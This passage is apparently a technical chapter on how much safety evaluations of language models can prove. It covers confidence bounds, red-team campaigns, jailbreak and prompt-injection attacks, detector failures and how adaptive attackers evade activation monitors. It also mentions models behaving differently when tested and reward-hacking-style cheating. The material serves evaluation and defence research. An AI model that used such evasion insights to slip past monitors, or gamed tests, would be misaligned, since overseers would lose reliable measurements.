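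## How much a given number of tests can support

Suppose that attackers after release draw their inputs from the same distribution as the testers did, so that $P_{\text{dep}} = P_{\text{eval}}$, and that nobody changes the system. Then the measured failure rate differs from the true failure rate in deployment only because of sampling error, and the likely size of that error depends on the number of tests.

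### When every test passes

If a system fails on a share $p$ of inputs, $n$ independent tests all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 520 tests, the size of AdvBench, the limit is 0.57%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to $-3$, so the limit for $n$ tests is roughly $3/n$. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The largest series was compatible with up to 4 such injuries per 1,000 operations, and the smallest with up to 120 per 1,000.

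No prompt injection worked against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If these scenarios count as independent tests, they give an upper limit of 2.3% on the true success rate. A limit calculated this way falls below the true rate at most 5% of the time. If the judge catches only half the harmful outputs, the limit doubles.

When $k$ tests fail, the limit is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, p^{j} (1-p)^{n-j} = 0.05.$$

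If 520 tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.57%. One failure raises it to 0.91%. These are Clopper–Pearson bounds, which are exact for independent tests.

### How far a clean result should change a deployer's mind

Kaur asks how strongly a clean result favours one failure rate over another. Suppose a deployer thinks a system's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or half that. The system has a 0.5% chance of passing all 520 tests at the higher rate and a 7.4% chance at the lower rate. A clean result therefore moves the deployer's odds from even to about 14 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. But if the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances of a clean result are 59% and 77%, and the odds move only to 1.3 to 1.

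In general, a clean result multiplies the odds that the system has the higher rate $p_u$ rather than the lower rate $p_s$ by

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1 - p_u}{1 - p_s}\right)^{n}.$$

The table uses this formula with $p_s = p_u/2$. It also gives the chance that a system with the higher rate passes every test (false certification).

| Higher rate $p_u$ | False certification with 520 tests | Tests to get that below 5% | Clean tests to shift the odds tenfold |
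|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 29,956 | 46,049 |

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 tests, a clean result can't halve the odds if $p_u$ is below about 0.0014%. At that rate, a million attempts after release would still produce about 14 successes. For harms this rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

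The deployer needs a larger shift in the odds when releasing an unsafe system would be much worse than delaying a safe one. If it would be 100 times as bad, and the odds start even, the deployer needs a hundredfold shift. That takes 915 clean tests when $p_u$ is 1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the harm rates are assumptions. A developer can use the table to see what test results to expect if the rate were 0.1%, but nobody has measured whether 0.1% is realistic for a given kind of harm.

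Kaur concludes that at a failure rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure. This is easy to misread, because both results favour the safer system at that rate. A system that failed 1% of the time would average about five failures on 520 prompts, so even a single failure is fewer than expected. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a single failure favours the riskier system by a factor of 1.5 and is stronger evidence than a clean result.

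Comparing the failure rates of two systems takes more tests than setting an upper limit on the rate of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,700 prompts for each system. With 520 prompts each, the chance is 23%.

### Prompts that share a template

These calculations treat every prompt as a separate piece of evidence. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and a system that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. If each template has $m$ prompts and their results have correlation $\rho$, a common correction replaces $n$ with an effective sample size:

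$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

If a test uses 52 templates with ten prompts each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and that it is better to model the correlation directly by letting each template have its own failure rate. If those rates follow a beta distribution, the upper limit on the overall failure rate after a test with no failures rises from 0.57% to 0.82%. If all ten prompts from a template always gave the same result, the test would amount to 52 observations, and the limit would be 5.6%.

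*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which make a similar adjustment. They don't help when a test finds no failures, because the scores are then identical and the standard error is zero. They can also mislead in small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared ways of calculating intervals on simulated clustered data, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters was accurate at every sample size.

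Developers also need to say what they are counting. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't work out the rate per response.

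### What one answer per prompt can miss

A prompt that gets a refusal on the first try may get a harmful answer on the thousandth. The elicitation probability of a prompt, written $h(x)$ in the earlier formulas, is the probability that a sampled response to it shows the harmful behaviour.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. When Llama 3.1 8B gave a single answer, choosing the most likely token at every step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 samples, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 18%. Some of the answers counted as harmful may be mistakes by the automated judge, since a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for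 63% of requests. Olmo's 18% is well below that, so the judge seems to have made fewer mistakes, at least on ordinary refusals.

Wording also made a large difference. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without attempting a jailbreak. For one request, the most effective rewording raised Phi-4's estimated elicitation probability from about one in a million to 19%.

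Estimating such small probabilities by plain sampling takes many samples. Angell and colleagues instead sampled from a version of the model they had altered to be less safe, then corrected for the alteration. For example, a harmful answer with probability 0.0001 under the original model and 0.01 under the altered one counts as a hundredth of a harmful answer each time it is sampled. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, but it requires access to the model's weights.

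Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, prove lower limits on the probability that a single prompt elicits a harmful answer. A model generates text one token at a time, so the probability of any complete answer is the product of its token probabilities. Their algorithm searches for harmful answers and adds up their probabilities. The true probability of a harmful answer is at least this sum. The sum can therefore prove that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe, since the search may have missed harmful answers.

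### Forecasting the worst prompt

A model may receive millions of times as many prompts after release as it did in testing, and the worst of them will probably be worse than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how much worse. They convert each elicitation probability $h$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln h),$$

and plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect the top end of this plot to be roughly a straight line. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it.

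On such a line, $-\ln h$ for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor every time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 works once in a million tries ($10^{-6}$), and the worst in 1,000 works once in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast for the worst prompt is $10^{-2.67}$ (0.2%) in 10,000 prompts and $10^{-1.78}$ (1.7%) in 100,000. Evaluators can therefore forecast failures at a larger scale even from a test in which the model refused every prompt.

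Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. For four versions of Claude, they used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could read directly from the model.

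The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 requests, made from 900 requests, were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. But the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of the forecasts missed by less than one order of magnitude, the others must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000.

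In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The average forecast error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also forecast the chance of getting the harmful sentence at least once when sampling one answer to each of many prompts. This chance can be high even if no prompt works often, because the small probabilities add up.

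These forecasts all assume that the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. The simulated attackers did not adapt to the model, and Jones and colleagues leave both adaptation and distribution shift to later work.

### When the extrapolation fails

The zero-failure limit holds for any distribution of elicitation probabilities, but a forecast for the worst prompt also depends on the shape of the distribution's upper tail. If a test in the running example happens to miss family 4, the highest elicitation probability in the test is 5%, and none of the scores indicates that family 4's is 60%.

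Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, prove that the forecast can be far too low when the test happens to lack a rare, dangerous kind of input. They also tried it on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, measuring the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters.

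A tiny distribution shift can make such a forecast badly wrong. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that the worst prompts from two distributions can differ by an arbitrarily large amount even when the KL divergence and the 1-Wasserstein distance between the distributions are arbitrarily small. For example, if one deployment prompt in a million is of a new and dangerous kind, the average failure rate hardly changes, but ten million prompts will include about ten of that kind. In an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, drawing the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks raised the squared forecast error from 3.1 to 13.8.

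The proposed remedy is to train the model until its failures follow the line. In the password experiment, this training reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the model much less likely to reveal the password. But it needs examples of the rare attacks, so it doesn't help with kinds of attack the developer hasn't seen.

### Tests drawn from recent traffic

A developer can bring $P_{\text{eval}}$ close to ordinary use by testing a new model on conversations that people had with the previous one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results from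 real use.

Over three releases, the predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking", which occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, 21 times the predicted rate of 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. So for ordinary users, the assumption that next month's inputs resemble last month's seems to hold fairly well.

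A very simple alternative is to assume that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation's predictions were better than this in only 11 of the 20 categories. It was more useful when rates changed, with better predictions in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

These results are weak evidence of robustness to attackers, because the old conversations contain only what people tried against the old model. They won't include a jailbreak that someone invents for the new model. OpenAI still considers traditional evaluations better for rare but severe risks.

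### Counting campaigns instead of prompts

A red team can set an upper limit on the success rate of attackers who use entirely different prompts, if it counts campaigns rather than individual prompts. A campaign is one whole attempt to break the system, including every try that builds on earlier ones. As Kaur points out, an expert who sends 100 prompts and adjusts each based on the last answer has run one trial. An independent trial has to start afresh, with a different person or random seed and no information shared between trials.

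The choice of unit makes an enormous difference. If 60 campaigns of 100 prompts each all fail, treating the prompts as 6,000 independent tests gives a limit of 0.05%. Treating the campaigns as the tests gives

$$1 - 0.05^{1/60} = 4.9\%.$$

Let $q_{\text{red}}$ be the probability that a red-team campaign succeeds against the system, and $q_{\text{att}}$ the probability that a real attacker's campaign does. If

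$$q_{\text{att}} \le q_{\text{red}},$$

any upper limit on $q_{\text{red}}$ also covers the attacker. This is a linking assumption, but it doesn't require the two sides to send similar prompts, only that the red team succeed at least as often.

In the running example, testers who keep using whichever family works would soon settle on family 4, so a few campaigns would reveal the weakness that the average failure rate hides.

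A system at the 4.9% limit per campaign is still poorly protected against many attackers. At that rate, the probability that 100 independent attackers all fail is $0.05^{100/60}$, or 0.7%, so there is a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. To show with 95% confidence that 100 attackers have at most a 5% chance of any success, the red team would need 5,841 campaigns with no successes, or about 58 for every expected attacker.

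The 99% applies only if the true rate is as high as the limit, and the true rate may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using a 95% limit to make further predictions can backfire. A Bayesian calculation averages over the possible rates, but the answer depends on what the deployer believed before the test. If the deployer considered every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, then after 60 clean campaigns the chance of at least one success among the 100 attackers is 62%. With another common default, the Jeffreys prior, it is 39%. The paper notes that such supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions, and recommends using whatever real information is available.

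Attackers who share methods aren't independent either. If all 100 use the same published technique, they may succeed or fail together. For a given success rate per attacker, this lowers the chance that any of them succeeds, but makes a success much more damaging because many attackers succeed at once.

### A red team at least as strong as the attacker

The limit on $q_{\text{red}}$ describes an average campaign, so it holds for attackers only if they are no better than the average tester. That is harder to ensure than that they are no better than the best tester. Suppose an expert runs one campaign in ten and succeeds 40% of the time, while the other testers never succeed. The average success rate is 4%, and 60 campaigns have about a 9% chance of producing no successes. The red team would then report a limit of 4.9%, but attackers as good as the expert would break the system 40% of the time.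 A developer worried about experts needs a separate limit based only on experts' campaigns.

Campaigns by the same people also add less evidence than the same number of campaigns by different people. If six teams each run ten campaigns, and a team that fails once always fails, the 60 campaigns provide only as much evidence as six independent ones, and the limit is 39%.

A developer can give the red team advantages that attackers lack. Testers can see which prompts the safety filters block, try thousands of prompts without losing their accounts, and attack each layer of protection separately. The developer can also set a campaign's length to match the effort it expects from attackers. If ten-hour campaigns all fail, that doesn't show that an attacker who spends a month would fail too, because more time gives more chances to succeed.

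But attackers may speak a language that no tester speaks, or hold the key to a planted backdoor. They also keep working after release, with methods and AI tools that didn't exist during testing. So the inequality may hold at release and fail a year later, even if nobody changes the system. Before release, a developer can check the testers' time, tools and access, but can't compare their success rate with that of people who haven't attacked yet.

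### Known-vulnerable systems as controls

If a red team finds nothing, the system may be secure or the red team may be weak. To tell these apart, Kaur proposes a positive control, a reference system known to be vulnerable. Suppose the red team breaks the control in nine campaigns out of ten. If the new system were equally vulnerable, five campaigns against it would all fail with probability $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. If the team breaks the control in only one campaign out of ten, five campaigns against an equally vulnerable system would all fail with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%, so five failures are very weak evidence that the new system is secure.

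The red team's success rate against acceptably safe systems matters too. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system and $q_0$ the probability that it succeeds against a safe one. After $n$ clean campaigns, the odds that the system is unsafe change by the factor

$$\left(\frac{1 - q_1}{1 - q_0}\right)^{n}.$$

With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, one clean campaign makes the odds nine times lower. A fixed benchmark used to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds as much. With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.85$, five clean campaigns together lower the odds by a factor of less than nine. If both rates are 0.9, the factor is 1, and no campaign result helps tell the two kinds of system apart. This could happen if the judge counts harmless answers as successes, or if testers have access that no real attacker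 would have. Kaur chose these rates for illustration and did not measure them on any real red team.

Even if a red team breaks safe and unsafe systems equally often, its results can still limit estimates of its own success rate. Five campaigns without a successful attack put an upper bound of 45% on $q_{\text{red}}$, regardless of the team's results against other systems. But if the team normally breaks nine systems in ten, five failures in a row are so unlikely that testers should first check whether their tools were working.

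A red team's success against a control model with no safety training doesn't show that the team could find a subtle weakness in a well-defended model, because the control is easy to break. Developers could plant weaknesses of varying difficulty and measure how often the team finds each one. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build models that could serve as controls but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, in which case the success rate on the control overstates how well the team would do against the real target.

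Measuring $q_0$ is harder because it requires a system known to be acceptably safe. If testers can only put an upper limit on $q_0$, using that limit in the formula gives a cautious estimate of the evidence.

Developers can also use controls to partly check whether the red team is at least as strong as attackers in deployment. They can invite outsiders to attack the same vulnerable system under the same conditions and compare their success rate with the red team's. If the outsiders succeed more often, the 4.9% limit probably doesn't apply to them.

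## Experiments in which the attacks change between test and retest

Some experiments test the same systems under one set of attacks and then under another, which stands in for attacks the testers didn't foresee. The systems' failure rates may change between the two tests even if their ranking stays the same. A deployer choosing between two systems may need only the ranking, but a deployer deciding whether to release a system at all needs its failure rate.

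### Image classifiers with new pictures and new attacks

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a large early experiment of this kind on 706 image classifiers built to resist small changes to pixels. It measures robustness as the share of attacked images that a classifier still labels correctly. The retests changed either the attack or the pictures (for example, by adding noise, blur or fog) and kept the other the same.

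On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, average robustness fell by 18 percentage points with new images and by the same amount with new attacks. The classifiers' rankings were much more stable when only the images changed. For most such changes, a straight line relating the classifiers' old scores to their new ones explained more than 90% of the variation. A developer can use this line to predict another classifier's new score, but only if someone has already tested other classifiers under the same change, which is impossible for an attack that doesn't exist yet.

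When the attack changed, how well the line fit depended on how similar the new attack was to the old one. The line explained over 70% of the variation when the new attack also made limited changes to pixels, but almost none when it warped the image or limited how different the image looked to a viewer.

The table gives the robustness of four of the classifiers on CIFAR-10. The second rank uses the average of the two retests.

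| Training method | Original test | New pictures | New attacks | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% | 1 | 2 |
| HAT | 60.9% | 35.1% | 30.2% | 22 | 57 |
| HE | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% | 70 | 3 |
| FBF | 43.3% | 25.3% | 24.8% | 111 | 112 |

BDM stayed ahead of FBF, but its lead shrank from 27 points to 19 with new pictures and 11 with new attacks. HAT fell in the ranking partly because it lost 46 points to Gaussian noise, compared with an average of 9. HE rose because it lost much less than the others to new attacks. Weak correlations became weaker when Li and colleagues left out the poorer classifiers. The ranking was therefore least reliable among the strong classifiers, the ones a deployer would choose between.

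### New categories of harmful request

In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) examined how well choosing the safest language model on some requests carries over to new ones. Using published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories, they picked the model with the lowest harm rate on one part of the requests, then compared it on the remaining requests with the model that was safest on those.

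Even without any shift, the second model has an advantage because it is chosen in hindsight, which favors lucky results. Random splits, in which both parts contain the same categories, measure that advantage. With two models to choose from, the gap between the chosen models averaged 0.3 percentage points on random splits and 4.5 points when the second part contained only categories missing from the first. With all 44 models to choose from, the gap was 3.0 points on random splits and 11.3 points on new categories.

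The old ranking was still somewhat useful. The model chosen from all 44 produced harmful output on about 11% of requests in new categories, while a model picked at random would have done so on about 34% of them. On AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection against AI agents, holding out whole groups of tasks raised the difference from 0.3–0.4 points to about 2.8 points.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Without the copyright category, which supplied 100 of the 393 requests, the extra loss for pairs of models shrinks from 4.1 points to 1.1. The 11.3-point figure comes from counting an output as harmful if either of two automated judges flagged it, and with one of those judges alone it falls to 1.2 points. Three of the seven collections of safety tests met the criterion for a larger loss that Bhatti and Vaddina had registered in advance. In three of the other four, some models had no observed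 harm, which left little room for a difference.

Holding out a category simulates attackers with new goals but not new methods, so it probably understates how much a ranking can change when attackers invent a method.

### Detectors in new domains

A filter can also fail after a shift by blocking harmless inputs. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured how often prompt-injection detectors miss attacks and how often they block harmless prompts. Shire and Kim trained three detectors on the same data: a simple model that counts words and word pairs, and two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They tested the detectors on new prompts from the same sources, on prompts about medicine, law, finance and code, and on harmless prompts, taken from public collections, that mention topics such as security or system instructions.

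The $F_1$ score in the table combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1.

| Detector | $F_1$, same sources | $F_1$, new domains | Harmless prompts blocked, same sources | Harmless prompts blocked, security and related topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.966 | 0.951 | 5.1% | 46% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 0.889 | 2.5% | 46% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 0.960 | 1.2% | 31% |

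In the new domains, DeBERTa stayed in first place, but DistilBERT fell behind the word counter. This was mainly because DistilBERT caught only 44% of the attacks in code, while the word counter caught 92%. In each of the other three domains, DistilBERT caught at least 99%.

No alarm threshold solved the problem with harmless prompts. Shire and Kim looked for one that kept $F_1$ at 0.95 or higher on the original sources while blocking at most 10% of the harmless prompts from public collections. The lowest rate DeBERTa reached at that $F_1$ was about 23%. Training on more harmless prompts, which the researchers had written, almost eliminated false alarms on similar prompts but left most of the false alarms on prompts from public collections. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern with attacks, where training on one kind left a model vulnerable to another.

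Shire and Kim chose the harmless prompts to be difficult, so the 31% doesn't predict how many ordinary requests DeBERTa would block. One language model generated the attacks in new domains from fixed instructions, and nobody adapted them to the detectors. The experiment can reveal a weakness such as DistilBERT's trouble with code, but good results in four domains don't rule out a similar weakness in a fifth.

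### Detectors facing new attack mechanisms

In *MECHAUDIT-40*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) changed the attack itself. They collected 40 attack mechanisms, five in each of eight categories, and ran them on five open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. Their detector reads a model's internal activations while the model processes a prompt, and raises an alarm if the activations resemble those produced by known attacks or differ too much from those produced by harmless prompts.

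They trained the detector on all but one attack mechanism, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each mechanism. On average it caught 81.1% of attacks, with false alarms on 0.7% of harmless inputs. When they left out the mechanism's whole category, the average detection rate fell only to 78.1%. This is good evidence that a detector can recognise some kinds of attack that were absent from its training data.

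However, the detector needs harmless examples from the model it protects. When Guo and colleagues also moved it to a new model without recalibrating it, it caught only 5.0% of attacks because the alarm threshold was wrong for that model. Its scores still separated attacks from harmless inputs fairly well, with a randomly chosen attack scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless input about 92% of the time.

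The average also hid an important difference between detectors. The table gives results for mechanisms missing from training.

| Detector | Average share of attacks caught | Share caught for the worst mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' detector | 81.1% | 50.4% |
| Linear model on activations at all layers | 90.7% | 0.5% |
| Text model using short word sequences | 92.7% | 0.0% |

If attackers used all 40 mechanisms equally often, the text model would be the best choice. But an attacker who discovered which mechanism the model misses could use that mechanism every time and never trigger an alarm. The same attacker could evade Guo and colleagues' detector about half the time.

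These figures describe detection rather than prevention, because many of the attacks failed anyway and an alarm did little to predict which would succeed. Guo and colleagues assumed that attackers don't adapt to the detector. An attacker who knows that the system monitors the model's activations could search for prompts that keep those activations looking normal, and the tests on held-out mechanisms don't measure how hard that would be.

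### Predictions for factors listed in advance

Predictions from a test can work well if the testers know what may change. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predictive Red Teaming* with two programs that control a robot arm using camera images. Under normal conditions, each program picked up the requested object about 65% of the time. The researchers listed twelve possible changes, including coloured lighting, a new table background, distracting objects, a person standing nearby and a different table height.

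For each change, they edited 100 ordinary camera images to include it. They then measured how far the program's internal representation of each edited image was from those of its training images. They set a distance threshold that about 35% of ordinary images exceeded, matching the normal failure rate. They used the share of edited images beyond this threshold as their prediction of the new failure rate. Garg and colleagues use a threshold in much the same way to predict accuracy without labels.

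Researchers tested the predictions in more than 500 trials with the real robot. The average difference between predicted and measured success rates was 10 percentage points for one program and 19 for the other. With about 20 trials per condition, chance alone would produce an average error of up to about 9 points, so the 10-point difference is about as small as the experiment could show. The 19-point difference is too large for chance alone to explain.

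The method also ranked the twelve changes fairly well. The rank correlations between prediction and measurement were 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The method correctly predicted that changing the table height would do much more harm than having a person nearby. In reality, the new height reduced the success rate from about 65% to 10%, while the person made little difference.

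Developers can use a ranking of weaknesses to decide what to fix first, even if the predicted levels are imprecise. Majumdar and colleagues collected about an hour of extra training data in each of the three conditions where they predicted one program would do worst. Its success rate in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold. The program also improved in other lighting and background conditions for which they had collected no new data.

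Red teams for language models rarely work on a problem this favourable. The method can't predict the effect of a change that nobody has listed, or of one that doesn't show up in the camera images, such as a heavier object. The table's height also doesn't change in response to the robot's weaknesses. A saboteur who could choose the conditions would change the height every time, so the relevant success rate would be 10%, regardless of the average over the twelve changes.

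### Risk against attacker effort

A single success rate also doesn't show how much effort the attack took. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a curve. For each number of steps $\lambda$, the curve plots $\hat{R}(\lambda)$, the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds within $\lambda$ steps, against $\bar{C}(\lambda)$, the average computation used per request up to that point.

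The most effective attack can depend on the attacker's budget. In the running example, suppose a long conversation from family 4 takes as much effort as ten encoded prompts from family 3, and tries are independent. An attacker with a budget of five prompts has a 23% chance of success with family 3 and can't use family 4. With a budget of ten prompts, the chance is 40% with family 3 and 60% with family 4. A deployer therefore needs to know the highest success rate that any available attack reaches at each budget.

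Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three attacks for up to ten steps each: GCG, PAIR and a set of stock jailbreak templates. The table gives the success rates after ten steps on 200 harmful requests. Tulu 3 is an open model with published versions from four stages of training, and SafeRL is a version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, base model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
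| Tulu 3 after training on example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3 after preference training | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen3 4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 67% | 75% | 83% |

The four stages of Tulu 3 kept the same order of robustness under all three attacks, although the last two were nearly tied under GCG. The order of the two Qwen3 versions changed with the attack, as SafeRL was much more vulnerable than the original to GCG but less vulnerable to PAIR. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to SafeRL's safety training, which used attacks written in ordinary language. The ranking under PAIR also depended on the budget, with the original model safer at low budgets and SafeRL safer at higher ones.

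If attackers can choose among the three attacks, SafeRL looks better overall. The best attack on it succeeded 83% of the time within ten steps, compared with 98% for the best attack on the original. The least computation needed to reach a 50% success rate with any of the three was about 16% higher for SafeRL.

Computation is an imperfect measure of effort. Reaching 50% with GCG took 20 times as much computation against the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as against the 0.5-billion-parameter version. Most of that increase comes from running a model about 15 times as large. Someone who attacks a model through a free website doesn't have to supply the extra computation, and the curve leaves out the hours a person spends inventing a jailbreak.

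The curves also end after ten steps, and none of the attacks was adapted to a particular defence. A curve that has levelled off shows that one method has stopped producing new successes, but an attacker can switch to another method.

### Attacks tuned to the defence

In all these experiments, the researchers used attack methods without redesigning them for each system. When Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to each of 12 defences, the attack success rate typically rose from near zero to over 90%. They checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out flaws in the automated scoring.

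The low attack success rates originally reported for the defences clearly did not hold when the attacks changed. The experiment can't show whether the defences kept their ranking, because the researchers used different benchmarks for different defences and warn that the figures aren't necessarily comparable.

Even the strongest retest gives only a lower limit on what an unrestricted attacker could achieve, since another team might have found a better attack.

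### Judges that make different errors on different attacks

Changing the attack can also change how accurately the judge scores the outputs. Scores from two attacks are comparable only if the judge flags about the same share of harmful outputs, and wrongly flags about the same share of harmless ones, under both attacks.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of the harmful outputs from each of two attacks. The first attack succeeds 20% of the time, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of its harmless outputs, so its measured success rate is 19.6%. The second attack succeeds only 10% of the time, but its outputs are strange enough that the judge wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones, so its measured success rate is 27%. The second attack looks more dangerous, although it succeeds half as often.

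*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports a real case of this kind. The researchers obtained human labels for 6,642 outputs from four open models, produced with several attacks and with plain harmful requests. One attack, Best-of-N, makes many slightly altered attempts and keeps any that the judge flags. On one model, it had the highest success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

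In a balanced sample, four commonly used judges were on average only slightly better than chance at separating harmful from harmless outputs. Their accuracy also depended on the model being attacked. With plain harmful requests, one judge was right 45% of the time on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on answers from a larger Gemma model.

These accuracies are lower than a judge would achieve on all outputs. To save labour, people labelled only outputs that another automated judge had already flagged, of which 22% were really harmful. This removed most of the obvious refusals, which judges usually score correctly. Because people didn't label the unflagged outputs, the study couldn't measure how much harm the flagging judge missed, and its success rates are corrected only for false alarms.

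Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because for some requests they were almost unanimous and still wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first, because a single false alarm can otherwise count as a successful attack. Testers can also have people label a sample of outputs whenever the attack or the model changes.

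The bounds for limited shifts assume that the failure function $h$ stays fixed while the mix of inputs changes. A developer who relies on a judge measures a different function, the probability that the judge flags an output. A bound calculated from those measurements applies to the share of outputs that the judge will flag after release. It applies to the share that are actually harmful only if the judge remains accurate on the new outputs.

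### How well rankings survive a change of attack

Guo and colleagues also recorded how often each of their 40 mechanisms succeeded, so we can compare the same five models under very different attacks. The table shows the average success rate of the five mechanisms in each of three categories.

| Model | Rewording the request | Encoding the request | Poisoning documents or memory |
|---|---|---|---|
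| GPT-OSS 20B | 19% | 6% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51% | 16% | 21% |
| Qwen3 4B | 51% | 18% | 41% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63% | 33% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 63% | 38% | 48% |

Attack success rates varied greatly between categories, but the order of the models changed little. The success rate against GPT-OSS was six times as high with poisoned documents or memory as with encoded requests. DeepSeek-R1 was the most vulnerable model in all three categories, though only narrowly in the first, and Llama was always next. Attacks succeeded least often against GPT-OSS for 28 of the 40 mechanisms, but Gemma was more robust than GPT-OSS to all five that poison documents or memory. Some of these differences may come from scoring, because an automated judge assessed free-form answers while fixed rules checked other outcomes.

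In Ehghaghi and colleagues' results, as with the image classifiers, the ranking of models changed less when the attacker's requests changed than when the method of attack changed. For the nine models that faced all three attacks, the rank correlation between success rates is about 0.7 for GCG and PAIR, and about 0.9 for the templates and either GCG or PAIR. When Ehghaghi and colleagues repeated the tests with a second set of harmful requests, the rank correlation between the two sets was at least 0.91 on every measure.

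Models' rankings therefore change less than their scores in these experiments. A large difference between a weak model and a strong one usually persists, but the leading models can change places, so rankings help least when choosing between models with similar scores. A ranking is also suspect if one system has trained on attacks similar to those in the test, as SafeRL's results against PAIR and GCG illustrate.

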